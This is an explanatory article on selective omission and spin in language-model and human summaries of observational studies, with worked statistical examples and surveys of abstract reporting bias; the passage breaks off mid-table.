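# Omission of Significant Results in Automated Summaries of Observational Studies

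## What an observational study reports and what a summary keeps

In an observational study, researchers compare people who received different treatments or had different exposures in the ordinary course of life, not by random assignment. About nine in ten research papers in clinical specialty journals report observational studies, according to *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting them (Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues, 2007).

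Language models now write short summaries of observational studies, and some clinicians may read nothing else about the study. A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a study finds that patients on a certain drug have fewer hospital admissions for asthma but more for gout. A summary that mentions only asthma would give readers the wrong idea of the drug. A summary can also present a difference as a finding when the study did not establish it.

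### One result, from health records to a sentence

*RWESummary* (Mukerji, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete example, from a medical question to the finished text. The question was whether people with lung disease who take one type of diabetes drug go to hospital more often than those who take another. The two types were GLP-1 receptor agonists (such as the drug in Ozempic) and SGLT2 inhibitors. The analysts searched health records from 2015 to 2024 for adults with asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways). They kept those who received one type of drug within a year of their diagnosis and never received the other. That left 34,273 people in the GLP-1 group and 20,571 in the SGLT2 group. The analysts then checked whether each person had a hospital stay in the next three years for any of seven reasons. A hospital stay for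 each reason is a separate outcome, meaning something a study measures and compares between groups.

The comparison is an odds ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 GLP-1 patients went to hospital for every 1,000 who did not, and 25 SGLT2 patients for every 1,000 who did not. The odds are 0.010 and 0.025, so the odds ratio is 0.010 / 0.025, or 0.4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. When an outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two risks, which is how most readers interpret it. When more than about one person in ten has the outcome, the two ratios can differ substantially. *Real-world evidence for primary care* (von Pressentin, Motlhatlhedi and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for studies that start from patients who already have a disease.

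These are the actual results in the example:

| Hospital stay within three years for | Odds ratio | Confidence interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma exacerbation | 0.866 | 0.665 to 1.13 | 0.28 |
| Asthma | 1.03 | 0.919 to 1.14 | 0.66 |
| Bronchiectasis exacerbation | 0.40 | 0.155 to 1.03 | 0.058 |
| Bronchiectasis | 0.624 | 0.379 to 1.03 | 0.065 |
| COPD exacerbation | 0.988 | 0.863 to 1.13 | 0.86 |
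| COPD | 0.969 | 0.889 to 1.06 | 0.48 |
| Gout | 0.858 | 0.696 to 1.06 | 0.151 |

In the third row, the estimate for sudden worsening of bronchiectasis is 0.40, so the odds were 60% lower in the GLP-1 group. The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data under the study's assumptions, and here it runs from odds more than 80% lower to odds 3% higher. The usual confidence level is 95%. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, this means that 95% of intervals built this way will contain the true value if all the assumptions hold, not that a particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

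The p-value is the probability of getting data at least this far from "no difference" if there were no difference and the statistical model were right. On the logarithmic scale, where "no difference" is zero, an odds ratio of 0.40 becomes −0.916. The width of the interval gives a standard error (the typical size of the random error in the estimate) of about 0.483, so the estimate is 1.90 standard errors from zero. If the drugs did not differ, chance would produce a distance at least that large, in either direction, about 5.8% of the time, so p = 0.058.

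A result is statistically significant if its p-value falls below a threshold that the researchers chose in advance, usually 0.05. The bronchiectasis result is not significant, but it would have been if the same estimate had an interval ending at 0.99 instead of 1.03. Significance does not mean that an effect is large, important or causal, since even a trivial difference will be significant with enough patients. A p-value above 0.05 also does not show that two treatments are equal, which Greenland and colleagues list as a common misreading. The asthma and bronchiectasis rows are both "not significant", but the asthma estimate is close to 1 with a narrow interval, while the bronchiectasis estimate is far from 1 and very uncertain.

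In the last step, a language model received the question, the study design and the results, and wrote one paragraph. The paragraph accurately gives the size and make-up of the two groups and reports that none of the seven outcomes differed significantly, with a p-value for each. However, it omits the seven odds ratios and their intervals, and therefore the contrast between asthma and bronchiectasis. Vandenbroucke and colleagues ask that abstracts give estimates with their intervals, and consider it insufficient to state only whether an association is significant.

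### Confounding, and why there are so many outcomes

Doctors do not prescribe diabetes drugs at random, so the patients taking each drug can differ in other ways. In the example, the SGLT2 patients were 64 years old on average and 26% had congestive heart failure, compared with 57 years and 16% for the GLP-1 patients. Older people with heart failure are hospitalized more often whichever drug they take, so a raw comparison would make the GLP-1 drugs look better than they are. This is called confounding. A third factor is associated with the treatment and also affects the outcome, and its effect is mistaken for the treatment's. Confounding can create an association or hide one. Vandenbroucke and colleagues give the example of oral contraceptives. If doctors prescribe them less often to women with raised blood pressure, women on the pill will have less heart disease, and the pill will seem to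 protect the heart.

Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways. The analysts in the diabetes example used propensity score matching. They used each patient's records to estimate how likely that patient was to receive one drug rather than the other, then compared patients with similar scores. But matching can balance only recorded factors, and health records have gaps, typing errors and undocumented changes in practice, as von Pressentin and colleagues point out. The confidence interval does not account for these limitations because it reflects only random variation. A careful summary of an observational study therefore uses "was associated with fewer admissions" rather than "prevented admissions", which requires a study design that can support a causal claim.

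The results table is long for a more practical reason. In a cohort study, the design used in the example, researchers start from the exposure and follow people forward, so they can count anything that happens afterwards. Once the records are in a database, adding another outcome takes little extra work. Checking many outcomes also makes medical sense, because a drug that helps the lungs may harm something else. Some studies are designed to cover many outcomes. *Childhood maltreatment and health in the UK Biobank* tested one exposure against 414 outcomes among participants in a large British health database.

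When a study tests many associations, some will probably be significant by chance. The Biobank analysis ran 419 tests for each level of maltreatment, and at a threshold of 0.05 about 21 of them would be significant even if maltreatment were related to nothing. The researchers corrected for this. Von Pressentin and colleagues recommend naming one primary outcome before the study begins, which also gives anyone who later summarizes the study a place to start.

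### Studies on demand

Real-world evidence (RWE) usually means the results of observational studies that use routine data, such as health records and insurance claims. Until recently, each study needed a team. *It is time to learn from patients like mine* (Gombar, Callahan and colleagues, 2019) describes a consultation service at Stanford for doctors with questions that no guideline answered. One doctor asked whether patients with a first, mildly raised result on a blood-protein test go on to develop cancer. A physician, a data specialist and a data scientist answered such requests with a written report that included a clinical interpretation and the limitations. The team estimated that such a service could answer 15 to 20 complex questions a week, at about $550 each.

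Software has since taken over much of this work. Low, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems*, describe ChatRWD, a product of Atropos Health, where several of them worked. A language model turns the clinician's question into a formal study design, which the user can correct before the study runs. The system then looks up definitions of the relevant diseases and drugs, generates the code that selects patients from the records of 63 million people, runs the statistics and summarizes the output. The trade publication HIT Consultant (March 2026) reported that a later Atropos product was in use at Stanford Medicine, where clinicians could order a new observational study without leaving the patient's record. Atropos Health says the product also offers evidence on treatment options before the physician asks.

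Far more observational studies could be done. *FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang et al., 2026) reports that nearly one billion patients in 83 countries already have records in one shared format. Most studies on those records still depend on people with a rare mix of clinical, statistical and programming skills, and several groups are trying to remove that limit. *ProCARE* (Fan, Han et al., 2026) automates the whole process, including the final report. One recurring failure it identifies in such systems is a report that turns descriptive statistics into clinical claims the analysis cannot support.

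Mukerji and colleagues argue that automated studies create a need for automated summaries. A team that answers 20 questions a week can write its own reports, but a system that completes a study within hours for any clinician who asks will soon produce more results than people can write up.

### Two kinds of summary

Summarizing a study may mean condensing a finished article. OpenEvidence, another product in the comparison by Low and colleagues, retrieves published papers and drug labels and compiles an answer from them. In a finished article, human authors have already decided which outcomes go in the abstract and which appear only in a table. The model starts from their ranking and can repeat its faults.

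Automated summarization may also mean turning a structured table of results into prose, as in the diabetes example. There is no article in this case, so the model makes the first selection of results itself. The rows have a uniform format, and nothing marks one as the main result unless the question or the instructions do. An outcome the model leaves out may never reach a reader, because nobody else has written up the study. Checking is easier in one respect, because a reviewer can check row by row which outcomes appear in the text, whereas people may reasonably disagree about what the results of a long article were.

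### Omission, commission, selective reporting and spin

Suppose the gout row in the table had shown a significant increase, with an odds ratio of 1.40, a confidence interval from 1.10 to 1.78 and a p-value of 0.006. A summary that covered the six lung outcomes but not gout would then be an example of omission, which means leaving out information that is in the source. Commission means adding information that the source contradicts or does not contain. A sentence about fewer deaths in the GLP-1 group would be an example, since the table has no row for deaths.

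Selective reporting means choosing which results to report or stress based on what they show. For example, a research team might measure all seven outcomes but publish only the gout result because it was significant. Spin is wording or emphasis that makes results look more favourable than the data support, such as calling the bronchiectasis result (p = 0.058) "a promising trend towards fewer flare-ups".

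Every short summary omits something. Omission is selective when the result itself influences whether the outcome is mentioned, and establishing this usually requires comparing many summaries. With human authors, readers naturally suspect a motive, such as the wish to publish or to please a sponsor, although Vandenbroucke and colleagues call over-interpretation "common and human" even among people who try to be objective. Applied to a language model, "selective reporting" implies no motive and means only that the summaries include outcomes with one kind of result more often than outcomes with another. The cause might be an instruction in the prompt, a length limit, or reporting patterns in the human-written abstracts in the model's training data.

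A summary errs if it drops a significant outcome or presents a non-significant one as a finding. Dropping the gout result is an omission. Writing that GLP-1 drugs "reduced" bronchiectasis flare-ups presents an uncertain difference as an established one. That is commission if the wording contradicts the source and spin if it only overstates the result, though the border between the two is not sharp. These errors all depend on the 0.05 threshold, which Greenland and colleagues and other statisticians would rather not use to sort results at all. Calling a summary incomplete also requires a completeness criterion, a rule that says which results a summary must mention. The RWESummary benchmark bases its rule on the p-value.

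Researchers can estimate statistically how much each of these errors would distort a reader's beliefs, even before anyone has counted how often it happens. To count errors by human authors, researchers have compared abstracts with full articles and articles with their earlier protocols, and some have reanalyzed complete databases to see which results were never published. Work on language models is newer and consists of benchmarks, comparisons of model-written summaries with their sources, and tests of whether a second model, used as a judge, detects that a result is missing. Experiments on readers test whether a distorted summary changes what people conclude.

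## How leaving out or promoting a result distorts the evidence

This example and its numbers are invented. Researchers compare 20,000 older adults who took a new heart drug with 20,000 similar adults who took an older drug, and count four outcomes over the next year.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.91 | 0.0009 |
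| Fracture | 1.35 | 1.08 to 1.69 | 0.009 |
| Stroke | 0.70 | 0.47 to 1.04 | 0.08 |
| Fall | 1.01 | 0.96 to 1.06 | 0.69 |

Odds ratios below 1 favour the new drug. The admission and fracture results are both significant but in opposite directions. The stroke estimate is further from 1 than the admission estimate but is not significant.

### Three misleading summaries

Suppose a summary reads: "Patients on the new drug had fewer hospital admissions. Strokes and falls did not differ significantly." Both sentences are accurate, but the summary omits the increase in fractures. A reader would conclude that the drug has a benefit and no known harm. Mentioning falls makes the omission more misleading, because readers will probably assume that fractures did not differ either.

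Suppose that 250 of every 10,000 people on the older drug went to hospital and 70 broke a bone. If the associations are causal, the odds ratios imply about 49 fewer admissions and 24 more fractures (interval about 6 to 48) per 10,000 people on the new drug, or roughly one extra fracture for every two admissions avoided. Given these figures, a doctor could reasonably keep a patient with osteoporosis on the older drug, but a doctor who read only the summary would see no reason to.

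Another summary might read: "The new drug was associated with fewer admissions and more fractures, and it prevented stroke." A reader would take stroke prevention as established, and perhaps as the main reason to prescribe the drug, because a 30% reduction in strokes sounds better than a 20% reduction in admissions. But if 30 in 10,000 people on the older drug had a stroke, the interval runs from about 16 fewer strokes per 10,000 people to one more. The word "prevented" also implies that the drug caused the reduction.

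A summary that keeps only the significant results would read, "The new drug was associated with fewer admissions and more fractures." This is much better than the other two, and it would pass a completeness check that covered only significant outcomes. But a reader cannot tell whether the researchers looked at stroke, and someone who knows they did will probably assume they found nothing. The reader also misses the reassuring result on falls, which might help explain the fractures. If people on the new drug do not fall more often, perhaps their bones break more easily.

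All four results fit into two sentences: "The new drug was associated with fewer hospital admissions (odds ratio 0.80, 95% CI 0.70 to 0.91) and more fractures (1.35, 1.08 to 1.69). Strokes may also be less common, but the estimate is uncertain (0.70, 0.47 to 1.04), and falls were about equally common (1.01, 0.96 to 1.06)." A length limit is therefore a weak reason to leave one out, although some selection is unavoidable when summarizing the 414 outcomes of the UK Biobank study.

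### Two non-significant results with different meanings

The stroke and fall results are both non-significant but support different conclusions, like the bronchiectasis and asthma results in the GLP-1 example. The standard error on the log scale is about 0.20 for stroke and 0.025 for falls, so the study measured the effect on falls about eight times more precisely.

With a standard error of 0.20, a reduction in stroke is significant only if the estimated odds ratio is 0.67 or lower. If the new drug really lowers the odds of stroke by 20%, as much as it appears to lower the odds of admission, a study of this size would have about a 20% chance of a significant result. This chance is called the study's power for an effect of that size. About four in five such studies would show "no significant difference" even though the drug works.

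For falls, the interval runs from 4% lower to 6% higher odds. Whether that counts as "no effect" depends on how large a difference doctors are willing to ignore. If they had decided beforehand to ignore any odds ratio between 0.91 and 1.10, the whole interval would lie inside that range, and the researchers could conclude that the two drugs do not differ meaningfully in falls. An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends such tests, or a close look at the interval, because a conventional p-value can provide evidence against "no effect" but never for it.

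A Bayes factor quantifies this contrast as the ratio of how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Here, one hypothesis is that there is no effect. The other is that there is a real effect of unknown size, with a normal distribution for the logarithm of the odds ratio and a 95% chance that the odds ratio lies between 0.5 and 2. The falls data favour no effect by about 13 to 1, while the stroke data favour a real effect by only about 1.6 to 1, which is hardly any evidence. Different assumptions about plausible effects would change these figures, but the contrast would remain under most reasonable ones.

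Published null results vary in how strongly they support "no effect". *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* covers the 207 original articles in the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, of which 21.7% reported a null result for at least one primary outcome. Across the 43 null results it examined, the support for "no effect" was strong on average but highly variable, and generally stronger in larger samples. A summary that gives only "not significant" leaves out this variation.

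Summarizing the invented study as "the drug reduces admissions but not strokes" also distorts the evidence, because it implies that the drug affects the two outcomes differently, which nobody has tested. Gelman and Stern (2006) warn that even a large gap between two significance levels can correspond to a small, non-significant difference between the effects. In a blog post on the same error, *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, Gelman uses two experiments with estimates of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the estimate of 25 is significant. The difference between the estimates is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero and is not significant.

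The same calculation works for admissions and stroke. The logarithms of the odds ratios are −0.223 and −0.357, which differ by 0.134. If their random errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.067² + 0.203²), or about 0.21, so the difference is 0.63 standard errors from zero (p = 0.53). The errors may be correlated because both estimates come from the same patients, but even a correlation of 0.5 would raise the difference to only about 0.75 standard errors. The study gives no good reason to think that the drug affects strokes less than admissions, and the estimated effect on strokes is actually larger.

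An uncertain result can also be useful when combined with later results. Suppose a second study of the same size finds the same odds ratio of 0.70 for stroke. Neither result is significant alone, but the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.14 and a p-value of about 0.013. If the summaries of both studies omit the stroke result, someone who relies on them can't combine the two.

### The cost of keeping only significant results

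Some of the results that pass a significance filter will be false. Suppose a study tests seven independent outcomes at the 5% significance level, and the treatment affects none of them. Each test has a 95% chance of being correctly non-significant, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If one test is falsely significant, a summary that keeps only significant results will report it and omit the other six. The chance of a false positive is usually somewhat lower when the outcomes are related, as with the overlapping lung admissions in the GLP-1 example.

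The filter also distorts estimates of real effects. Suppose a drug slightly raises the odds of some outcome, with a log odds ratio of 0.10 (an odds ratio of 1.11), and many studies estimate this effect with a standard error of 0.10. For a rare outcome, a study gets that precision from about 200 events in each group. The estimates average about 0.10, but an estimate is significant only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which means above 0.196 or below −0.196. Every significant estimate is therefore at least 1.96 times the size of the true effect.

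To find the average of the significant estimates, measure everything in standard errors. The true effect is 1, and the estimate is 1 + Z, where Z is a random error from the standard normal distribution. The result is significant in two cases:

- Z is above 0.96, which has a probability of 0.1685.
- Z is below −2.96, which has a probability of 0.0015 and gives an estimate in the wrong direction.

The total probability, about 0.170, is the power. The average size of a significant estimate is the integral of |1 + Z| over both regions, divided by this total. For the normal density φ, the integral of z·φ(z) from any point a upwards is φ(a). The region above 0.96 contributes 0.1685 + φ(0.96) = 0.1685 + 0.2516 = 0.4201. The region below −2.96 contributes φ(2.96) − 0.0015 = 0.0050 − 0.0015 = 0.0035. Dividing their sum, 0.4236, by 0.170 gives 2.49.

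Significant estimates therefore average about 0.25 in size, 2.5 times the true effect. Converted to odds ratios, the true effect is an 11% increase in the odds, while the typical significant estimate is a 28% increase. The non-significant estimates, 83% of the total, average about 0.07, and reporting them too would offset the exaggeration.

Gelman and Carlin call this factor the exaggeration ratio in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). It rises as power falls. At 80% power, the usual target for clinical studies, they calculate a ratio of only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes serious below 50% power, and below about 10% a significant estimate also has a substantial chance of having the wrong sign. To reach 80% power for the small effect above, each group would need nearly 1,600 events instead of 200.

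Their main example is a study of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios had mostly found differences of about one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from this study would overstate it about eightfold on average and would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction. Although the sample was fairly large, it was far too small to estimate an effect of that size reliably.

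van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove in general what earlier work had shown by simulation: exaggeration falls as power rises. Their formula gives the same 2.49 for a true effect of one standard error. They point out that it does not matter who applies the filter. A journal can do it by accepting only significant results, and readers can do it by looking only at the promising ones. The same reasoning covers a language model that selects rows from a results table by their p-values, even when it copies every number correctly.

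Printing the confidence interval next to the estimate does not solve the problem. Van Zwet and Cator also prove that when power is 50% or less, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In the example above, they contain it about 84% of the time.

The size of the problem in practice depends on the power of real studies. For randomized trials, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that a significant result from a study with median power overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9. Large database studies often have more power for common outcomes, but they may still record few events when a harm is rare. In the invented study, an increase in fractures would be significant only if the estimated odds ratio were at least about 1.25. If the true odds ratio is 1.15, any significant increase would therefore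 overstate the harm.

Van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards zero, more strongly when they are imprecise. If true log odds ratios in a field typically vary around zero by about 0.10, an estimate with a standard error of 0.10 should be halved. The average significant estimate of 0.25 would then become 0.125, close to the truth. The method is only as good as its assumption about typical effects. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique of Gelman and Carlin's approach, accepts that selective reporting inflates effects but prefers estimates that are directly corrected for that bias.

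### Whether to correct for many comparisons

The usual protection against false positives from multiple tests is to use a stricter significance threshold for each test. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With the four outcomes of the invented study, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the fracture result (p = 0.009) is still significant. If the researchers had tested seven outcomes, the threshold would be 0.0071 and the same fracture result would not be significant.

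Many epidemiologists dislike correcting for multiple comparisons. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) attributes the clearest objection to Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), Rothman argues that a correction reduces false positives only by increasing false negatives. For example, a study with 80% power to detect an effect at the 0.05 threshold has only about 54% power after a Bonferroni correction for seven tests.

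Rothman also rejects the assumption behind routine correction, that chance should be the default explanation for everything in the data. He argues that scientists study nature because they expect it to contain regularities, and that they should not let fear of false leads make them miss important findings. Savitz and Olshan (1998) defend a similar position in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, and think researchers should seldom use hypothesis tests.

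Rothman's argument is strongest for possible harms, where missing a real increase in fractures may hurt patients more than following up a false alarm. It is weaker if readers never learn how many outcomes the researchers tested, because a result with p = 0.03 means something different after one test than after forty. Correcting for multiple tests changes only whether the result is called "significant". The odds ratio of 1.35 and its ordinary 95% interval stay the same. A summary that gives the estimate, the interval and the number of outcomes tested lets readers draw their own conclusions, whether or not they agree with Rothman.

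### Small p-values in very large databases

Random error shrinks as a study grows, but confounding does not. Suppose a drug has no effect on an outcome, but its users are slightly sicker than non-users, which shifts the odds ratio to 1.03. With 200 events in each group, the standard error of the log odds ratio is about 0.10, and the shift is too small to detect. With 20,000 events in each group, the standard error is about 0.01, so the bias alone typically produces a result three standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.003. Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation together, so a small one does not identify which assumption is false.

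Researchers can check for such bias with negative controls, outcomes the exposure should not affect. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (Curman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared 399,615 Americans with a recorded diagnosis of psychological stress to the same number of matched people without one. It tested eight skin diseases and 22 negative controls, including ingrowing toenails, wrist cysts and appendix removal. About one of the 22 controls should be significant at the 0.05 level by chance alone, but ten were.

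One likely reason is that the people with a stress diagnosis saw doctors more often during the follow-up, 11.3 times a year compared with 8.7, and so had more chances to be diagnosed with something else. Matching balanced the two groups' recorded characteristics at the start but could not equalize what happened afterwards.

Curman and colleagues then used the controls to recalibrate their results, which widened each interval to include the bias as well as random error. None of the 22 controls remained significant. The notable association among the skin diseases was with hidradenitis suppurativa, which causes painful lumps under the skin. Its hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which people develop a disease, went from 1.20 (1.13 to 1.27) to 1.17 (1.00 to 1.37). The estimate barely changed, but the interval became nearly three times as wide on the logarithmic scale. The new p-value was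 0.049, just below the usual threshold but well above the 0.00625 that the researchers had set to correct for testing eight diseases. They concluded that the association did not persist.

The bias in that study was small on average, equivalent to a hazard ratio of 1.02, but it can be much larger. In *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, a study of antibiotics in three American healthcare databases, exposures that should have had no effect gave average rate ratios of 1.18 to 1.31. Calibration also has limits. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* explains that it assumes the negative controls share the causal structure of the outcome of interest, so ingrowing toenails may be a suitable control for one disease but not for another.

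A summary that ranks results by p-value can put a biased result first because it was measured precisely. In the invented study, the falls result would have become significant at an odds ratio of about 1.05, a shift that slight confounding could produce. Under a rule requiring every significant result, the summary would then have to mention falls but could still omit an uncertain, possibly large reduction in strokes.

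### The dispute over thresholds

Statisticians disagree about whether a threshold such as 0.05 should have any role in sorting results. The American Statistical Association's official position, presented in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), is that scientific conclusions should not be based only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, because passing it does not make a conclusion true or false. If researchers choose what to present based on the statistical results and do not tell readers how they chose, readers cannot interpret the p-values properly. The association asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and all the p-values they computed.

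In 2019 an editorial in the association's journal went further and recommended that scientists stop using the term "statistically significant". It also recommended that they ignore whether a p-value crosses a threshold when deciding which results to present or highlight. A commentary in *Nature* by Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, with 854 signatories, made a similar proposal. They wanted researchers to keep p-values but discuss which effect sizes are compatible with the data, and never conclude that there is "no difference" merely because p exceeds 0.05.

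Ioannidis (2019), in *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses*, objected that science needs some filter "to avoid drowning in noise". He regards 0.05 as a weak filter that researchers easily abuse, but thinks that removing it would make matters worse. Researchers who get p = 0.09 must now manipulate the analysis or spin the result as a "trend", but without a threshold, he argues, they could simply claim an important effect. He also thinks that the reformers worry too much about false claims of "no difference" and too little about false claims of a difference. He recommends setting the analysis and the rules for interpreting it before anyone sees the data, with thresholds stricter than 0.05 where appropriate. He adds that exploratory studies should be labelled as such and start from a default analysis, so that others can notice departures from it.

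Amrhein, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Abandoning statistical significance is both sensible and practical*, replied that filtering results by statistical significance amplifies noise, because p-values vary a lot from study to study. They argue that it also inflates effect sizes, encourages manipulation, and leads people to treat non-significant effects as zero and significant ones as the truth. They want researchers to report estimates and uncertainty for every quantity and to justify any exception. In response to fears of anarchy, they cite *Epidemiology*, which banned statistical significance in 1990 and became a leading journal.

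The president of the American Statistical Association appointed a task force, partly because readers might mistake the 2019 editorial for official policy. The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, published in 2021, defends p-values and significance tests as important tools when researchers apply them properly. The task force says thresholds help when someone has to act, but should reflect the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. In *Statistical significance and its critics*, Mayo and Hand (2022) argue on philosophical grounds that a test needs some threshold, though not the same one everywhere, because a claim has not been tested if no result could count against it.

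The two sides would treat the invented stroke result differently. Amrhein and colleagues would report the estimated 30% reduction in the odds and the range, from a 53% reduction to a 4% increase. Ioannidis would worry that a writer who likes the drug will keep the 30% and drop the range. Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to different decisions. A threshold can help to decide whether a summary may call stroke prevention a finding, but it is a poor way to decide whether to mention stroke at all, because selecting results by significance exaggerates effects, as the calculations above show. Even the task force, which defends significance tests, warns that highlighting a few persuasive results may distort the evidence.

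Ioannidis prefers preset rules, and one could guide the second decision. Before seeing any results, the researchers could list the outcomes that every summary must include, such as admissions as the primary outcome, stroke as a possible benefit, and fractures and falls as possible harms. Every summary would then include the fracture result, whether its p-value was 0.009 or 0.9.

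## Human-written abstracts compared with the full studies

Researchers summarize their own observational studies in abstracts. An article may contain dozens of results and its abstract only two or three, so comparing them shows which results people keep when space is short.

Kavvoura, Liberopoulos and Ioannidis (2007), in *Selection in Reported Epidemiological Risks*, made this comparison for 389 articles, most of them from 2004 and 2005, about risk factors measured on a continuous scale, such as diet or the level of a substance in the blood. Every abstract included at least one relative risk, their collective term for odds ratios, hazard ratios and similar measures. A significant relative risk appeared in 342 abstracts (88%), but only 169 (43%) included a non-significant one.

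Those figures alone could mean that most of the studies' results were significant. Kavvoura and colleagues therefore picked 50 of the articles at random and counted every relative risk in their abstracts and full texts.

| Median number of relative risks | Significant | Non-significant |
|---|---|---|
| In the abstract | 2 | 0 |
| In the full text | 9 | 6 |

Significant results outnumbered non-significant ones in 33 of the 50 abstracts, and the reverse was true in only five. In the full texts, significant results were more numerous in 28 and non-significant results in 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If two results were drawn at random for the abstract of an article with nine significant and six non-significant results, both would be significant about 34% of the time. At least half of the 50 abstracts had no non-significant results.

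The count probably exaggerates the gap because it included only results with a number attached. An abstract that said "coffee was not associated with stroke" without giving the relative risk was not counted as reporting a null result. The researchers excluded 30 otherwise eligible articles because they gave no exact figures, and 57% of those abstracts mentioned a non-significant result.

Kavvoura and colleagues also looked at how researchers divide a continuous risk factor into groups. They explain that the same data might give a relative risk of 1.10 when the upper half of people is compared with the lower half, and 1.50 when the top fifth is compared with the bottom fifth. Comparisons of extreme fifths should therefore give the largest relative risks, but in this sample they gave the smallest, and relative risks from comparing halves were 1.36 times as large on average. Kavvoura and colleagues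 conclude that researchers choose extreme comparisons when an association is weak. But the estimates based on fifths also had standard errors about half the size, and reporting only significant results inflates estimates more in small studies. Almost every article used just one way of dividing people, so this sample can't show which explanation is right.

### P-values in abstracts

Pocock, Collier and colleagues (2004), in *Issues in the reporting of epidemiological studies*, examined 73 articles published in leading journals in January 2001, excluding studies of treatments. Two reviewers recorded the p-value of the first result in each abstract, calculating it if the article did not give one. The p-value was above 0.05 in only ten articles and between 0.01 and 0.05 in 26. Pocock and colleagues interpreted the cluster of 26 as a sign of publication bias, since significant findings are easier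 to publish.

Authors had many results to choose from when writing their abstracts. Ten articles contained more than 100 estimates each, and one had 264. Few authors said in advance which hypotheses they were testing. Of the 43 articles with subgroup analyses, 34 claimed that an association might differ between groups, but only eight reported a test of that difference. But Pocock and colleagues did not count the significant and non-significant results in the full texts, so their survey cannot show whether authors selected results when writing the abstract or earlier.

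Gøtzsche (2006), in *Believability of relative risks and odds ratios in abstracts*, found a similar pattern in a larger sample. The first result in the abstract was significant in 84% of both the 130 cohort studies and the 130 case-control studies (which start from people with and without a disease and look back at their exposures), compared with 70% of 260 randomized trials. Seventeen of the observational studies had a first p-value between 0.04 and 0.06, and all 17 were below the significance threshold of 0.05. If results just above and just below the threshold were equally likely to appear, all 17 would fall below it about once in 130,000 samples. Gøtzsche could recalculate some of the trials' p-values and found several of the significant ones wrong or doubtful. He could not do this for the observational studies because their results were adjusted for confounders.

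Most p-values reported in abstracts are still significant. Huber and Fuchs (2026), in *Bibliometric analysis of the reporting of p values in the summaries*, extracted p-values from anaesthesia abstracts published up to 2025. In observational studies, 78% of the p-values were significant, compared with 68% in randomized trials. Among observational studies with at least one p-value in the abstract, the first was significant in 85%. The extraction missed results reported only with a confidence interval and could not distinguish primary from secondary outcomes.

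The largest survey, *Evolution of Reporting P Values in the Biomedical Literature, 1990-2015* (Chavalarias, Wallach and colleagues, 2016), covers biomedical research of all designs. It used software to search nearly 13 million abstracts and the full text of 844,000 articles. Among those that contained p-values, 96% of abstracts and 96% of full texts had at least one of 0.05 or lower, which might suggest that abstracts represent their articles fairly.

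Although 96% of both the abstracts and the full texts that reported p-values included at least one significant one, the share of p-values that were significant could still differ greatly between them, because a text with more p-values is more likely to include a significant one. The abstracts contained about three p-values each on average, and the full texts about nine. If p-values were independent, 96% of texts with three would include a significant one when two-thirds of all p-values were significant. With nine, only 30% would need to be significant. These shares are illustrations rather than estimates, since p-values from one article are not independent and their number varies widely. The 96% also leaves out abstracts that expressed significance in other ways. *Statistical significance and publication reporting bias in abstracts of reproductive medicine studies* counted confidence intervals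 and verbal statements as well as p-values, and found at least one significant result in 77% of abstracts with any of these.

A better comparison uses the sizes of the p-values. Ioannidis (2019), in *What Have We (Not) Learnt from Millions of Scientific Papers*, returned to the same data, which he had helped to collect. In the full texts, p-values of 0.05 were 11% more common than p-values of 0.001 or less, but in the abstracts they were 41% less common. In major clinical journals, they were 16% less common in the full texts and 73% less common in the abstracts. Publication bias cannot explain this shift, since both sets of p-values come from published articles. The software missed most p-values in tables, where authors tend to report results most completely, so the real shift may be larger.

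### Spin and missing harms

Counting p-values reveals nothing about whether the abstract describes the results fairly. Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015), in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, had two researchers independently read the abstract and full text of 128 studies of treatments, published from 2011 to 2013 in 25 journals from one publisher. They looked for spin in favour of the treatment, whether or not the authors intended it. At least one example appeared in 107 abstracts (84%). The types that bear most closely on omission and overstatement were these:

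| Type of spin | Abstracts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal language | 68 (53%) | An antiviral drug "resulted in complete resolution of retinitis", in a before-and-after study of 10 patients |
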